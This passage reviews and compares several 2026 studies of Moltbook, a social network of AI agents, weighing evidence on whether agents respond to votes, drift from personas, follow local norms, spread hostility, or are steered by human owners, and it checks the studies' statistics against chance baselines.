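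Two large studies from February 2026 seem to disagree about whether the agents influence each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents hardly react to votes or to posts they comment on. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents respond strongly to upvotes, follow local norms and pass on conflict. But the studies cover different posts and define influence differently.

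| | Li and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Launch to 8 February | 27 January to 28 February |
| Posts | 290,251, excluding any repeated over 1,000 times | 1,044,201 |
| Posts with a comment | 81% | 34% |
| Measure of response to votes | Whether later posts resemble the agent's better-rated ones | Posting and similarity to the persona after the most upvoted post |
| Comparison for that measure | Votes shuffled among the posts | None |

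Much of the difference in the data comes from a scheme for creating digital tokens, in which agents posted short machine-readable messages. These messages make up 57% of all posts in MoltNet. On 9 February, the day after Li and colleagues' data end, agents posted 356,389 of them, 96% of that day's posts.

### Responding to votes

Li and colleagues represented each post by an embedding and took an agent's posts ten at a time. Within each ten, they averaged the 30% with the best scores and the 30% with the worst. They then measured whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the good ones and away from the bad ones:

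NP = [d(next, bottom) − d(current, bottom)] − [d(next, top) − d(current, top)]

Here d is the distance in meaning between two averages, and a positive NP means the agent has adapted to the votes. The values centred on zero, so an agent's next posts were as close to its unpopular posts as to its popular ones. The values looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes.

Feng and colleagues instead measured what share of an agent's posts came after its most upvoted one, and interpreted a share above half as a response to being rewarded with upvotes. The share was about 60% among the most popular agents and about 35% among those in the middle of the popularity ranking.

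These figures need a baseline. Suppose that votes have no effect, so that the top post is equally likely to be any of an agent's n posts. On average, the share of posts that come after it is then

(n − 1) / 2n

This is 33% for an agent with three posts, 38% for one with four, and close to 50% for one with many. The 35% in the middle of the ranking is therefore about what chance would produce for agents that rarely post, while the 60% at the top is higher than chance. Upvotes may encourage posting, but the 60% would also arise if popular agents got their best scores early, when fewer posts competed for attention.

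The second effect is that after their most upvoted post, 71% of agents wrote posts that were less similar to their stated personas, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the reward, but they also found that agents generally move away from their personas over time. Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity of everything they had written so far fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. The token messages are another possible cause. An agent that started publishing them after its most popular post would seem to have abandoned its persona, because a string of code has little in common with a persona description.

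Both sets of results can be true. An agent might post more after a success without writing more of what succeeded, or drift away from its persona without moving towards anything that other agents liked. Li and colleagues' negative result is the stronger evidence on whether votes *cause* agents to change, because their study included a test with shuffled votes. But the result applies only to agents with at least twenty posts, and an average of ten embeddings could miss a change in tone.

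### Local norms and spreading conflict

In 130 of Moltbook's 189 larger submolts, Feng and colleagues found at least one group of similar posts that a language model judged to follow a clear norm. Li and colleagues found that Moltbook as a whole did not become more uniform. The average meaning of a day's posts settled quickly, but individual posts stayed as different from each other as before. These findings are compatible because a site can contain many communities with their own styles and still be varied overall.

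A shared style doesn't prove that the agents adapted to each other. If people set up similar agents and those agents join the same community, their posts will look alike even if no agent has changed. To separate influence from selection, one would have to follow agents that move between communities, but about 86% of agents took part in only one submolt.

The reaction to the token messages is better evidence of agents upholding a norm. Feng and colleagues found 886 different posts that discussed the scheme in submolts about other subjects, and 305 of them complained about it. Some complaints came from communities the messages had never reached. Objecting to spam is a social act, but an agent can do it without any beliefs about what the spammer thinks.

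Hostile comments also clustered within discussions. When the original post was hostile to another agent, 13.7% of the comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. After an early hostile comment, 25.9% of later comments were hostile, compared with 11.1% otherwise. Some subjects may simply provoke more hostility, so the figures don't prove that one hostile message caused another. Most hostile comments received no reply.

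Li and colleagues looked for a longer-lasting effect by comparing the twenty posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone's post with the twenty it wrote afterwards. They measured how similar each set was to the post the agent had commented on. On average, the similarity did not change, and the comparison with random posts from the same day gave almost the same result.

An agent can answer an angry post angrily and then return to its usual subjects. The angry post is in its prompt while it writes the reply, but may no longer be there a day later. According to earlier research summarized in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an agent's behaviour depends mostly on its SOUL.md file rather than on social feedback. Agents can edit this file if they have permission. The inertia Li and colleagues describe may therefore be partly due to configuration,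 since an agent that starts every session from the same file has little chance to change.

Later comparisons with people also find that Moltbook's agents interact less closely. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) finds that most exchanges on Moltbook look like unanswered broadcasts, while mutual replies and longer chains are more common on Reddit. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) compares over 174,000 Moltbook agents with human groups such as conference visitors and office workers, and argues that a collapse of interactions among larger sets of agents limits their collective intelligence.

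### People behind the agents

A post on Moltbook may reflect what the agent's owner wanted rather than what the agent would have done by itself. *The Moltbook Illusion* cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's supposed 1.5 million agents. Anyone with access to the exposed system could also post in an agent's name.

*The Moltbook Illusion* tries to detect human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner can prompt it at any moment. Regularity is measured by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had a value below 0.5 and 54.8% had a value above 1. Li classifies the first group as autonomous and the second as human-influenced. None of six widely reported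 phenomena, including a religion based on crustaceans, started with a clearly autonomous agent.

The method probably undercounts autonomous agents, because agents don't have to post every time they wake. If an agent wakes regularly and posts with probability p each time, the coefficient of variation is √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the times it wakes has a coefficient of 0.71, which falls in the ambiguous middle range even if no human is involved. The coefficient drops below 0.5 only if p is above 75%.

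The site's 44-hour shutdown, which Li uses to validate the method, could also distort its results. An agent with nine intervals of four hours and one of 44 has a mean interval of 8 hours and a standard deviation of 12. Its value, the ratio of the two, is therefore 1.5 if the long gap counts, although the agent never missed its schedule while the site was running.

After the shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This supports a link between irregular posting and attentive owners, but it doesn't show who wrote any particular post. Signs of human involvement in the text, such as promotional language, were not significantly related to timing.

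Even a perfectly timed agent follows instructions that outsiders can't see. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* notes that researchers generally don't know which language models, prompts or memory systems the agents use. A few hundred agents that write in the same style may have learned it from each other, or they may share a model or a template. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that public records of Moltbook give only limited evidence about how autonomous its agents are. Owners can also step in later. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), an interview study of people who run Moltbook agents, describes how they keep the agents' output novel.

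Moltbook also has no control group. Researchers could test whether votes change an agent by running two copies with the same model, memory and SOUL.md file, and showing real votes to one and random votes to the other. They could test whether a social layer matters by letting both copies read the same posts but giving only one a record of the agents it has met.
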